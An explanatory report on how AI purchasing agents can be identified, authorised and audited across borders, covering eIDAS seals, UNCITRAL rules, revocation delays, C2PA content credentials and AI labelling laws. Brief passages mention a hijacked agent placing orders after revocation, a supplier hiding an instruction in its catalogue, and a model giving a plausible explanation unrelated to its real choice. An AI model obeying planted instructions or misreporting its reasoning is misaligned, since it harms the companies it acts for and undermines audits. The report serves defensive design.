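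The finance director's signature on the mandate shows that someone with the director's key allowed a certain kind of purchase, perhaps months ago. It doesn't show that the director wanted these 400 bearings. Contract law determines whether the order binds the manufacturer anyway. Approval of the individual order is much better evidence if the director sees the seller's signed checkout rather than the agent's summary, which could be wrong. Reece cautions that even then, the record can't prove that the person understood what they approved.

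## Checking a credential issued in another country

Suppose the finance director's credential comes from a Brazilian company that the Munich seller has never heard of. Every signature in the chain verifies, and the order is within the mandate. But the seller can't tell from the signatures whether this issuer checks passports and company registers or sells credentials to anyone who pays, because a fraudulent issuer's signatures also verify.

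The seller could look for a trust anchor that companies in both countries accept, rely on a law that gives the Brazilian credential legal effect in Germany, or agree with the manufacturer on which keys to accept. An anchor mainly helps the seller decide whether to ship the bearings. Legal recognition matters more if the manufacturer later denies in court that it placed the order. An agreement can help with both, but only for the companies that sign it.

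### One anchor for every country

With a single worldwide anchor, such as the one GLEIF provides for the vLEI, the seller installs one key and can check companies in any participating country without investigating each issuer itself. But whoever controls the anchor can shut out an issuer and every company that depends on it, and anyone who stole the anchor's key could forge credentials for any company. Governments that already run national identity systems also have little reason to give a foreign foundation that much control.

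Web browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and any one of them can cause harm. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for websites including Google's. Browsers accepted these certificates until browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities. A seller that accepts credentials from fifty issuers is similarly exposed to the least careful one. The seller can limit the damage by accepting each issuer's credentials only for companies in that issuer's country, and those from unfamiliar issuers only for small or prepaid orders.

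### Recognition under EU law

The EU's eIDAS regulation covers electronic signatures and other "trust services", including the electronic seals that organisations use to show that a document came from them. A seal suits an agent's order better than a signature, because under eIDAS only a human being can sign.

The strongest kind of seal is a qualified seal, which must come from a provider that an EU member state supervises and includes in its published trusted list. If the buyer were in Milan, the seller's software could find the buyer's provider in the Italian list. A German court would then presume that the sealed order came from the company and that nobody had changed it.

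A seal from a Brazilian provider gets the same treatment only if the EU has recognised Brazilian trust services. The EU can do this through an international agreement or, since a 2024 amendment, through an implementing act of the European Commission. Under either route, Brazilian providers must meet the EU's requirements for qualified providers, and Brazil must publish its own trusted list. An agreement must also be reciprocal. No such agreement or act appears to cover Brazil.

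Even if the Brazilian seal isn't recognized, eIDAS doesn't allow a court to reject it as evidence merely because it is electronic or not qualified. But the seller would lose the presumption and might need an expert witness to show that the seal was reliable. German law generally doesn't require a signature for a sale of goods, so the lack of recognition makes the order harder to prove but doesn't by itself make the sale invalid.

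The manufacturer could avoid the problem by getting a qualified seal from an EU provider willing to verify a Brazilian company. This is probably much faster than waiting for an international agreement. The seal would show where the mandate came from, but not whether the finance director had the power to grant it.

### UNCITRAL's reliability test

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that countries can adopt. Under its 2022 Model Law, recognition depends on how reliable an identity service is, and courts and authorities must disregard where the service or its provider is located (UNCITRAL, 2023).

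The service's method has to be "as reliable as appropriate" for its purpose. A court can consider the provider's own rules, its compliance with international standards, any supervision or certification, and any agreement between the parties. An emailed code might be enough for a €300 order of samples, while an order for €48,000 on credit would require a proper check of the director's identity. A method also passes if someone proves that it identified the right person, so the manufacturer couldn't escape a genuine order by finding a theoretical flaw in the method.

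This test is flexible, but the seller may not learn the result until a court rules. As Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains, the factors don't produce yes-or-no answers, and relying parties have to decide for themselves. The Model Law reduces the uncertainty by letting each country name an authority that can designate services in advance as reliable. A court then presumes that a designated service is reliable unless someone presents evidence that it isn't.

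A foreign service has the same legal effect as a domestic one if it provides an equivalent level of assurance, meaning confidence that the credential belongs to the right person. If the two countries define their levels differently, "substantially equivalent" is enough. UNCITRAL warns that turning this test into a list of strict technical requirements could obstruct trade. But there are no globally agreed levels, so someone has to compare, for example, Brazil's checks with Germany's. A country that lacks the resources to do this for every service may rely on another country's designations.

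The Model Law also gives the seller a claim against the issuer if the issuer causes a loss by neglecting its duties. The issuer can limit the value of transactions its credential covers, provided relying parties can easily find the limit. If the Brazilian issuer sets the limit at €10,000 and the seller accepts the credential for a €48,000 order, the seller bears the risk above the limit. The seller's software should therefore check this limit as well as the mandate's.

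An agent has no identity of its own under these rules, because the Model Law defines identity as a set of attributes that distinguishes a person. The rules could still cover the credentials of the manufacturer and its finance director, and the seal on the mandate. *Organizational Identity for Cross-border Digital Trade* (Marin and Castellani, 2025) proposes using the vLEI under the Model Law to combine a worldwide anchor with legal recognition. Marin works for GLEIF and Castellani for UNCITRAL's secretariat.

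The Model Law can't yet help with the bearings, because it has no force in a country until that country enacts it. A status table from UNCITRAL (2026) showed that neither Brazil nor Germany had done so by 1 September, and nor had China, France, India or Japan. The Commonwealth adopted its own model law in September 2025, which includes UNCITRAL's reliability tests, but its member states still have to pass legislation.

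UNCITRAL is still working on cross-border recognition of identity services, which its *Preparatory work on enabling end-to-end trade digitalization and paperless trade* (2026) lists among the topics of a January colloquium. Another UNCITRAL note (2026) describes work on combining the 2022 Model Law with UNCITRAL's other texts on electronic commerce.

### An agreement between buyer and seller

The manufacturer and the seller could, without waiting for their governments, sign a framework contract that names the director's public key, the issuers they accept and an address for urgent revocations. The contract could also set how quickly the seller must act on a revocation and who pays for orders that arrive before then. Under the Model Law, a court would take such an agreement into account when assessing reliability.

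Separate contracts become impractical as the number of companies grows. If 200 buyers each wanted to deal with the same 50 sellers, they would need 10,000 contracts. Under a common rulebook, like those card networks already use, each of the 250 companies would sign only once. A trade association or marketplace could write the rulebook.

The seller also has to confirm that it is signing the contract with the real manufacturer, since a fraudster could negotiate one too. A few phone calls and a credit report are worthwhile for a customer that orders every month, but this approach poorly suits an agent that searches worldwide for the cheapest bearings and may never buy from the same seller twice.

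### Drafts for authorisation across organisations

Software can obtain an unknown company's keys by downloading them from a published address, but Reece distinguishes this from establishing that the keys belong to the real company. Someone has to establish that at first contact, and Reece concedes that no mechanism removes the need for it.

After first contact, the seller can store the manufacturer's key and use it to check later orders. When the manufacturer changes keys, it can sign the new key with the old one, so the seller doesn't have to repeat the original check. The seller should still confirm an unexpected change by phone, because anyone who stole the old key could also sign a new one.

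*Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for cases such as a manufacturer whose agent checks stock at several suppliers, each with its own authorisation server. Under an existing OAuth method, the agent would have to register with each supplier separately, and registration wouldn't prove what the manufacturer had authorised.

Diaconu and colleagues build their design on OAuth's client metadata documents. The agent sends the supplier's server the web address that serves as its identifier, and the server downloads the agent's public keys and a signed credential from there. The server verifies the credential and applies its own rules to decide what the agent may do. They add the credential because ordinary metadata has a fixed set of fields, is visible to everyone and cannot be revoked. A credential lets the agent disclose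 only the facts that a supplier needs.

In the diagrammed exchange, the server gets the credential and the keys for checking it from the same address. A fraudster could publish a false credential and matching keys there, and the credential would verify. The seller still needs to get the issuer's key from a source it already accepts. The design makes keys easier to obtain but does not solve Reece's first-contact problem.

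The draft also deals with delegation between agents at different companies. If agent A delegates to agent B, B's authority can't exceed what A may delegate, what A actually grants, or what B's own credential allows:

authority(B) ⊆ delegable(A) ∩ granted(A, B) ∩ own(B).

Suppose the purchasing agent may delegate orders of up to €50,000 and grants a sourcing agent €20,000, but the sourcing agent's own credential limits it to €10,000. The seller should refuse an order for €15,000. A seller that checked only whether each grant was narrower than the one before would wrongly accept the order.

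Both drafts date from August 2026 and are individual proposals to the IETF. Reece sets out requirements and deliberately specifies no solution. Unless someone updates them, Diaconu and colleagues' draft expires in February 2027 and Reece's in March.

### What official programmes cover

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a project to show how existing standards, such as OAuth and OpenID Connect, can work for agents. The February concept paper for the project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), focuses on agents within an enterprise, where the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. The initial work excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it does not cover the Munich seller's problem.

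The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. The description still lists the demonstration project as "planned". A seller that wants practical guidance from NIST on foreign agents will probably have to wait for a later project.

The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has begun a series of three workshops on digital identity for people and agents. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* (2026) covers the first, held in Geneva. The foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, considers existing frameworks adequate for agents that work within one organisation or help users with their own data. Delegation across networks of agents is harder, and the foundation is developing an extension to OpenID Connect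 for software and people that act on someone else's behalf.

At the same workshop, the OpenID Foundation presented a comparison of national identity rules that is more useful for the Munich seller. A group called the SIDI Hub has analysed the rules in more than ten countries and is building a comparison tool. Separately, the United States, the EU, Australia and New Zealand are aligning the data that a digital ID can carry for banks, including how the issuer checked the holder's identity. If a Brazilian credential carried such data, the seller could compare the issuer's checks with its own requirements instead of relying on the issuer's name. But this work is about identifying people, not AI agents, and Brazil isn't among the four.

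Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published version 1.0 of its governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. GLEIF quotes the framework's argument that principles such as accountability still apply but "need to be translated into practice for Agents". The framework is guidance for organisations that use agents and doesn't require the Singapore payment provider to accept a Brazilian credential.

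The Singapore Consensus describes Chinese national standards, still under development, that would give software and instances separate identifiers. This could make faulty agents easier to trace within China. A foreign seller would have little use for a Chinese identifier without access to the register behind it and a way to verify its entries. A Californian operator whose agents buy from Chinese companies might also need identifiers in both the Chinese format and the one its other customers use.

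### A title with different powers

The seller can misunderstand a credential even when its issuer is well known. A German *Prokurist* is an employee with a broad power, defined by statute, to make contracts for a business. The company can tell its *Prokurist* not to sign contracts worth more than €10,000, but this limit generally has no effect on outsiders. The Portuguese word *procurador* looks similar, but in Brazil it refers to someone who holds a power of attorney and has the powers granted in that document, which might cover only dealings with the tax office.

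If the seller's software translated *procurador* as *Prokurist*, it could accept a mandate from someone with no power to buy bearings, even though the credential was genuine and the title correct. The title "finance director" is also not enough to establish what someone may sign, because one company may let its finance director sign alone while another requires two directors to sign for anything above a certain sum.

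A better credential would state the powers themselves, such as "may approve purchases of up to €200,000 a month, acting alone". The issuer would have to check those powers against the company's articles or the power of attorney, which takes more work than confirming a title. Until issuers do this, the seller could ask a new customer for the articles or power of attorney, with a translation, before the first large order on credit.

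Certificates of compliance raise a similar problem. In an example from Diaconu and colleagues, a European financial agent presents a credential stating that it complies with EU data protection law. The American institution that receives it has to decide whether compliance with EU law meets its own requirements, and shouldn't assume that the two sets of rules are equivalent.

### Five orders after a revocation

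A foreign seller may also learn too late that a credential is no longer valid. Suppose the Munich seller downloads the list of revoked mandates every ten minutes and relies on its saved copy in between. Seconds after the 9:00 download, the manufacturer revokes its agent's mandate because it discovers that someone has hijacked the agent. The agent places a €50,000 order at 9:01 and another every two minutes. By the next download at 9:10, the seller has accepted five orders worth €250,000 in total.

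In general, if the seller's information can be T minutes out of date and an order for a euros arrives every Δ minutes, the orders accepted after a revocation can total up to

a × ⌈T/Δ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is €50,000 × 5. T also includes any delay before the issuer publishes the revocation. If the issuer updates its list only once an hour, T is 70 minutes, and 35 orders worth €1.75 million could get through.

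The mandate's monthly limit would stop most of these orders if somebody kept a running total. With no earlier spending that month, the first four orders would reach €200,000 and the seller would refuse the fifth. If the manufacturer had already spent €150,000, only one order would go through. Sellers have to share the total, since the agent could send each order to a different seller.

If the manufacturer's own system keeps the running total, it already has the revocation on record and can refuse all five orders. A bank keeping the total would stop the fifth order but might let the first four through, unless the manufacturer had also told it about the revocation.

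Reece would require sellers to set a maximum age for their revocation data and to refuse orders when the data is older. This matters most during an outage. If the seller kept using its 9:00 list until 10:00 because the issuer's server was down, it could accept 30 orders worth €1.5 million. An attacker might cause such an outage. The rule also blocks honest customers from buying while the server is down, though the seller could accept their orders provisionally and confirm them later.

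At high volumes, fresh checks need far more computing than cached ones. GLEIF considers a case in which agents make about 28 million everyday American purchases a day, such as taxi rides and groceries, with four credentials to verify for each. It estimates that these checks would use less than one server's daily capacity with cached data, but would need thousands of servers if everything were fetched afresh. GLEIF expects real systems to need from tens of servers to a few hundred, depending on how old they let their revocation data become, and recommends measuring this in practice.

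The Munich seller has no such problem because it receives only a few large orders a day. It can use cached revocation data while agents browse its catalogue, then fetch the latest data for each order on credit. It should check again before the bearings leave the warehouse, which would catch all five orders in the example if they hadn't shipped by 9:10.

The seller could instead accept short-lived signed statements that the mandate is still valid, so that the issuer doesn't learn about every order. If each statement lasted one minute, at most one of the five orders would pass after the revocation.

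Very small payments justify a longer delay between credential checks. GLEIF imagines a million research agents each making 10,000 payments a day for data. Verification could then cost as much as the payments. But each agent would make only about 70 payments in ten minutes. At the $0.39 average that GLEIF reports for one payment network, a ten-minute cache would expose sellers to a loss of about $27 per revoked agent.

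## Marking the content an agent produces

Agents also make and publish files, and recipients may want to know where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. Suppose the Munich seller asks another of the Californian company's agents for a 30-second video of its bearings, and the company generates the video with its own AI model. The seller puts the video on its website and sends it to a distributor in Shanghai, who posts it on a Chinese video platform.

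The company can attach a Content Credential to the video. This is a signed record of a file's history, and its format is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

### How a Content Credential works

The video generator first writes a set of assertions, or statements about the file. According to C2PA, these can cover where and when the content originated, how it was edited and what part AI played. One assertion for the bearings video would state that a generative AI system created it. Another would contain the hash h = H(V), where V is the video data. The credential usually sits inside the file, so the hash must exclude the credential's bytes.

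The generator then writes a claim, c, which lists the assertions with their hashes and describes the software that made the credential. It signs the claim with its private key, d, to produce the signature s = Sign(d, c), and attaches a certificate. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, describe this certificate as evidence of which tool produced the credential.

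When a customer opens the video in an app that supports Content Credentials, the app recomputes H(V) and compares it with h. It also hashes the assertions, compares the results with the hashes in the claim, and checks that Verify(Q, c, s) returns true. If a reseller edits the assertion about AI, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the reseller edits the claim as well, the signature check fails.

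The reseller could still delete the whole credential and sign a new one with its own key, so the app has to check whose key it is by following the certificate back to an authority on a trust list. C2PA maintains this list and expects every validator to recognise its authorities. Organisations can add others for their own use. For example, a German trade association could run an authority for its members, but apps elsewhere would report those members' signatures as untrusted.

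The seller's marketing department may trim the video to 15 seconds. If its editing software supports the standard, the software adds a second credential that records the trim and lists the original video as an "ingredient". The new file doesn't contain the whole original, so later viewers can't recompute the original's hash. The software therefore checks the original on import and records the result.

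If the department uses ordinary software, the trimmed file will no longer match its hash. Someone can then open the file in software that supports the standard and sign it again. C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the unrecorded change. This continues the provenance chain, but the signer may not know what was changed.

### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential on the bearings video proves that someone with the generator's key signed these statements about the video, and that nobody has changed the video or the statements since. The statements may still be false, and every check would pass even if the video showed a bearing carrying two tonnes when the real one fails at one. The generator's signature also does not show whether the Munich seller approved the video or which agent requested it.

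A missing credential proves very little, because adding one is optional and a genuine file can easily lose its credential before it reaches the viewer.

In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could combine several images, including one from a camera without C2PA, and mark the result as authentic with a genuine signature (PetaPixel, *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, 2025).

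Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Honest photographers lost their proof of authenticity too. Cameras that hadn't reconnected to Nikon's online service kept signing pictures. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that online validation tools still accepted those cameras' pictures because the tools didn't check for revocation by default, and Nikon could not fix that by itself.

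Trusted time-stamps can limit the damage when a signing key is later compromised. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that a validator can use one to establish whether the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing. If a thief stole the video generator's key in March, customers could keep accepting videos time-stamped in January. Time-stamps couldn't help Nikon's customers, because the fault had been there from the first day.

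### Naming a company or an agent

The signer of a Content Credential is normally a machine. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that, since version 2.0 of the standard, the signature has represented the app, service or device that generates or modifies the content. To name people and companies, C2PA recommends specifications from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group.

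In the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, the holder of a credential signs a list of the other assertions. The Munich seller would sign a list that includes the hash of the video, so nobody could move its signature to a different video. The generator would then put the seller's signed statement into the claim and sign the claim as usual. A customer could see that the generator made the video and that the seller had attached its name to it.

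The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source software for reading these assertions, describes two ways to establish the name: a company can use a certificate, and an individual can use a third party, called an identity claim aggregator, that collects and verifies evidence of who they are. Two companies can have certificates in the same name, as the two companies called Stripe showed, so a company identifier would help. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Creator Assertions* page lists a task force on the vLEI, which could tie a video to a company's LEI.

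The credential could also identify the agent. C2PA lets others define their own assertions, so the Californian company could add one with the operator's name, the agent's instance identifier and a hash of the instructions it was working under. How much this would prove depends on who vouches for it. Under the standard, the signer vouches for "created" assertions, which come from the signer, but not for "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere. If the agent had used another firm's video generator, that firm would probably include the agent's identifier only as a gathered assertion. The Californian company could then sign the identifier itself, through an identity assertion.

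An instance identifier in every published file would also let competitors see which campaigns came from the same agent. Using a random reference for each video instead would avoid this, but the operator would need to keep a record of which agent each reference belongs to.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Anyone can remove a Content Credential from a file, and some websites do so automatically when they compress an upload. C2PA therefore also allows storing the credential online, where software can find it using a watermark or a fingerprint.

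A watermark is a pattern of small changes to the picture or sound that people don't notice but software can detect. It might contain a number used to look up the stored credential. Google's SynthID is one such system, according to EBU Spotlight (2026). Watermarks survive many ordinary changes to a file, but an attacker can often weaken one by having another AI model redraw the image. Attackers may also be able to copy a watermark into an unrelated video.

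Software can fingerprint a video without changing it. It calculates a short code from what the video looks like and searches a database for similar codes. Unlike an ordinary hash, a good fingerprint changes only slightly when someone compresses the file.

Take a simple fingerprint of 64 bits, where the software accepts a match if at most 10 bits differ. For two random codes, the chance of a false match is

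(1/2⁶⁴) × Σₖ₌₀¹⁰ C(64, k) ≈ 1 in 100 million.

In a database of 100 million unrelated files, each search would return about one false match on average. Real videos are less varied than random codes, so two videos of similar steel bearings on a white background could easily match. A lower threshold would reduce false matches but miss more genuine copies.

Neither method restores the original proof in full. The recovered credential contains the hash of the original video, which a compressed copy won't match. The customer learns that the copy closely resembles a video the generator signed, and has to compare the two to see whether anything important has changed.

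### Whether platforms show the marks

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second test in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 67% each. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

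Labelling rates depended heavily on which tool made the content. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every sample made by OpenAI's models. Meta's AI site didn't appear to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The samples are small, and the rates would change with a different mix of tools. The rates also measure the labels that viewers see, so a low rate could mean that the platform removed the metadata, ignored it or never received any.

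Viewers can also check a file themselves with a detector from the company whose AI may have made it. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such detectors at 13 companies and ran 243 tests for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images its own AI had generated.

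Given these results, the Munich seller shouldn't count on a social media platform to show its credential. The seller could keep the signed original on its own website and link to it from each post.

### The video in California

California's AI Transparency Act applies to the Californian company because the public there can use its video generator. The law used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold with immediate effect on 30 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

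The company must put a "latent disclosure", or hidden mark, in the video. The amendment, reproduced in CalMatters (2026), requires the mark to give the provider's name, the AI system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The mark can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. It must be extremely difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible, and the company must give the public a free tool to read it. A Content Credential with a watermark would be a sensible way to comply.

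SB 1000 removed the requirement that the company offer its users a visible label. A separate law from September could still require disclosure of a synthetic presenter if the seller also advertised in California, according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to detect provenance data and show it to users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

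### The video in Munich

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider of an AI system and its "deployer", the business that uses it. The provider has to mark the video in a machine-readable way and make the mark detectable. This applies to the Californian company, although it is outside the EU, because it offers its generator to European customers. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but an amending law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December (European Commission, 2026). That deadline has passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

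In June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* notes that no single technique yet meets all of the Act's four requirements of effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. The code therefore combines signed metadata with an invisible watermark. The press standards body IPTC (2026) believes C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it. Providers that sign the code must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that a journalist with an unknown video won't have to try each company's tool. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the providers' section.

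The Munich seller is the deployer, since it decided to use the agent for this video. It has to add a visible label if the video is a deep fake, a term the Act defines broadly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count AI-generated images that make a product look better than it is as deep fakes. A real bearing against an AI-generated background normally isn't a deep fake, but the agent generated this whole video, including the bearings, so the seller would be wise to label it. The hidden mark isn't enough, because viewers have to be able to see the label without a special tool.

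### The video in Shanghai

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and require both kinds of mark. A video needs a prominent notice on its opening frame and near the player. Its metadata must include a statement that AI generated the content, the service provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. These duties fall mainly on AI services that operate in China, and the Californian company does not operate there.

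The distributor still has to declare that the video is AI-generated when uploading it. The platform then checks the metadata and adds its own label, which states that the video is AI-generated if the required metadata is present. If the platform has only the distributor's declaration, the label states that the video may be AI-generated. If it has neither but detects signs of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI content. The platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata.

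A Content Credential may not count as the required metadata, because a Chinese national standard specifies its own format. The distributor could add the Chinese fields and the notice on the opening frame, but the notice changes the video, so the original hash would no longer match. The seller can avoid this by asking the Californian company for a separate Chinese version, with the notice and metadata already in place when the generator signs it.

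If the seller later finds a distributor in Mumbai, it will face a similar combination of requirements. Since February 2026, India has required online services that make synthetic audio and video to label it prominently and, where technically feasible, to embed permanent metadata or a similar mark with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to verify the answer.

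| Place | Hidden mark | Visible label | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier, created or altered | Not generally required of the AI provider | Not covered |
| EU | That AI generated or manipulated the content | Deep fakes and some published text | Covered, with exceptions |
| China | AI status, provider's name or code, reference number | Required for the video | Covered |
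| India | Unique identifier and origin, where feasible | Required for synthetic audio and video | Not covered |

In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Becker's office, the chairs of the group that drafted the EU's marking rules called them "aligned" with California's. That is largely true for the hidden mark in a video, since one well-designed credential could contain the details that both places require.

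None of these marks has to name the Munich seller or the agent. California and China require the name of the company behind the AI system. The European Commission advises providers not to process information about a content's creator to mark it. A seller that wants its name on the video should therefore add it in a separate identity assertion.

### Orders, invoices and contracts

The bearings purchase consists mostly of text. EU law covers text, but the Commission exempts source code, very short outputs and messages that only machines will process. If the purchasing agent sends its order directly to the seller's ordering software, the order needs no mark, but an email to a sales clerk does. The provider also has to ensure that the clerk knows they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The email doesn't need a visible label under the rule for published text, since it is private business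 correspondence.

Marking text is difficult. A clerk who copies the email's words into a new document leaves the metadata behind. A text watermark survives copying because it is in the words themselves. In one common method, the software secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each step and makes the model slightly prefer words from one half. A detector with the secret key then counts them. If g of n words come from the preferred half, it calculates

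z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4).

With 280 preferred words out of 400, z is 8, which almost never happens by chance. A message with 28 out of 40 has the same proportion, but z is only 2.5, and about one unmarked message in 120 would score at least that high. Purchase orders are often that short, and the model can't change part numbers or prices to suit the watermark. An earlier draft of the EU code let providers use fingerprints or logs where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, according to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

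The Munich seller rarely cares whether AI wrote an order, but it wants to know which company sent it and whether the amounts are correct. An electronic seal is better suited to this than Content Credentials, although the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* guidance notes that those can cover text as well as pictures. The manufacturer's software hashes the finished PDF, signs the hash with the company's seal key and embeds the signature along with a certificate. The certificate names the manufacturer, whereas an ordinary Content Credential would identify the software that produced the document. A qualified seal from an EU provider would also give the seller the legal presumption under eIDAS.

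Like the agent's signing key, the seal key belongs in separate software that enforces the mandate. That software needs access to the whole document. Some sealing services receive only a hash, to keep documents confidential, so they would seal an order without being able to check whether it was for €48,000 or €60,000.

Seals are also useful for invoices. A fraudster who breaks into the seller's email could change the bank account number on the €48,000 invoice. If the seller had sealed the invoice, the manufacturer's agent would detect the change. The fraudster could instead send a new invoice without a seal, so the agent should refuse unsealed invoices from a seller that normally seals them. If someone has hijacked the seller's invoicing agent, a false invoice may have a valid seal. The manufacturer should therefore confirm any new bank account by phone.

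Tax rules differ on whether an invoice needs a signature. EU law requires businesses to ensure that an invoice is authentic and unaltered but lets them use internal controls, such as matching it to the order and delivery. In Brazil, the standard electronic invoice for goods is a structured file that the seller must sign with a certificate from the national system, and the tax authority normally authorises it before the goods leave. An agent that invoices the manufacturer's Brazilian customers would need access to a service that can sign these files.

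German businesses generally have to keep invoices for eight years, but a seal's certificate may expire after two or three. A trusted time-stamp shows that the company sealed the invoice before the certificate expired. For very old documents, the archive may need to add a new time-stamp before the original algorithm becomes too weak.

A few contracts need more than a seal. Where German law requires written form and allows an electronic version, the parties need qualified electronic signatures. An agent can draft such a contract and send it to both companies, but a manager at each has to sign it. A sealed order is usually enough for the bearings.

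## Recording what an agent did and tracing it to someone

Suppose a manufacturer wanted 40 bearings, but 400 arrive in São Paulo. The seller has a sealed order for 400, so nobody doubts what the agent ordered. But the seal doesn't show whether an employee typed an extra zero, the purchasing agent misread the instruction, or another agent changed the number.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives a similar example. A traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Ordinary logs tend to contain only the last step, such as "payment executed", so the traveller can't tell which of the three agents to blame.

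### The record of one order

A usable record covers the request, the mandate the agent relied on, the checks and their times, each hand-over between agents, and the result. For the bearings, it might look like this, with all times on 3 November 2026 unless stated:

| Part | Entry | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Purchasing manager asks for 40 bearings, 15:58 | Manufacturer |
| Mandate | Hash of the mandate in force, with its limits of €50,000 an order and €200,000 a month | Manufacturer and seller |
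| Agent | Instance identifier, software version, model version | Operator |
| Hand-over | Sourcing agent may collect quotes for 40 bearings but not buy, 16:02 | Operators of both agents |
| Quote | Sourcing agent asks for 400 bearings, seller offers them at €120 each, 16:11 | Sourcing agent's operator and seller |
| Spending check | Within limits, €30,000 already spent in November, 16:29 | Manufacturer |
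| Seller's checks | Signature valid, mandate not on the 16:29 revocation list, 16:30 | Seller |
| Result | Order for €48,000 accepted, 16:30; shipped 5 November; paid 4 December | Seller, and payment provider for the payment |

The number changes between the hand-over and the quote, so the sourcing agent's operator is the first company to question. The purchasing agent also made a mistake, because it had the original instruction and ordered 400 anyway.

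All times are in UTC. When the seller accepted the order, it was 13:30 in São Paulo, 17:30 in Munich and 00:30 the next day in Singapore. Four companies using local time could easily argue about which event came first.

The entry for the seller's checks includes the time of the revocation list because a mandate recorded as valid may have been checked against an outdated list. The record should also include orders that the manufacturer's software blocked. If the agent tried to spend €60,000 five minutes before it sent the order for €48,000, the blocked order is an early sign that something was wrong.

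The operator should save the web pages the agent read, as the agent received them, because a supplier that hid an instruction in its catalogue can remove it the next day. Running the purchase again may not reproduce the mistake. Asking the agent why it ordered 400 is even less reliable, because a model can give a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its choice.

The companies also have to keep their parts of the record long enough. Under German law, the seller's claim for the price normally expires three years after the end of the year in which payment fell due, so a dispute over this order could start as late as December 2029. If the operator deletes its logs after thirty days, the seller will still have the order and the manufacturer will still have its instruction, but nobody will be able to show what happened between the two.

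### The architecture proposed to the IETF

Kühlewind of Ericsson and Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, want the parts of a record of an agent's actions to fit together even when different companies write them. Their draft proposes four types of record.

An interaction record contains what passes between a person and an agent, such as an instruction, an approval or a refusal. It can also contain a conversation between two agents. An action record describes something the agent did to another system, such as placing an order. A delegation record describes a hand-over of authority, including who gave it to whom and with what limits. An authorisation transition record describes a change in what the agent may do. If the finance director raised the limit per order from €30,000 to €50,000 at noon, this record would contain both limits, the time and the director's identifier.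 An auditor who reads these records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at 16:30.

To give the records a common reference, each request carries an "audit context" in its headers or inside an access token. The context names the acting agent and the party it acts for. It also includes a trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole job, and the identifier of the event that led to the request. The seller copies the trace identifier into its own record, so an auditor can later match that record to the purchasing manager's instruction without a central system having to monitor the whole transaction.

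Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the architecture assuming that nobody trusts the agent. An agent's account of its own behaviour may be useful to its operator, but it is poor proof for anyone else. They therefore want an independent auditing service to sign the records, and services such as the seller's to record each request as it arrived. But the draft is unclear about who writes the action record. In one passage, the agent writes it. In another, it is made at the point where the action took effect, which would make it much better evidence for the seller.

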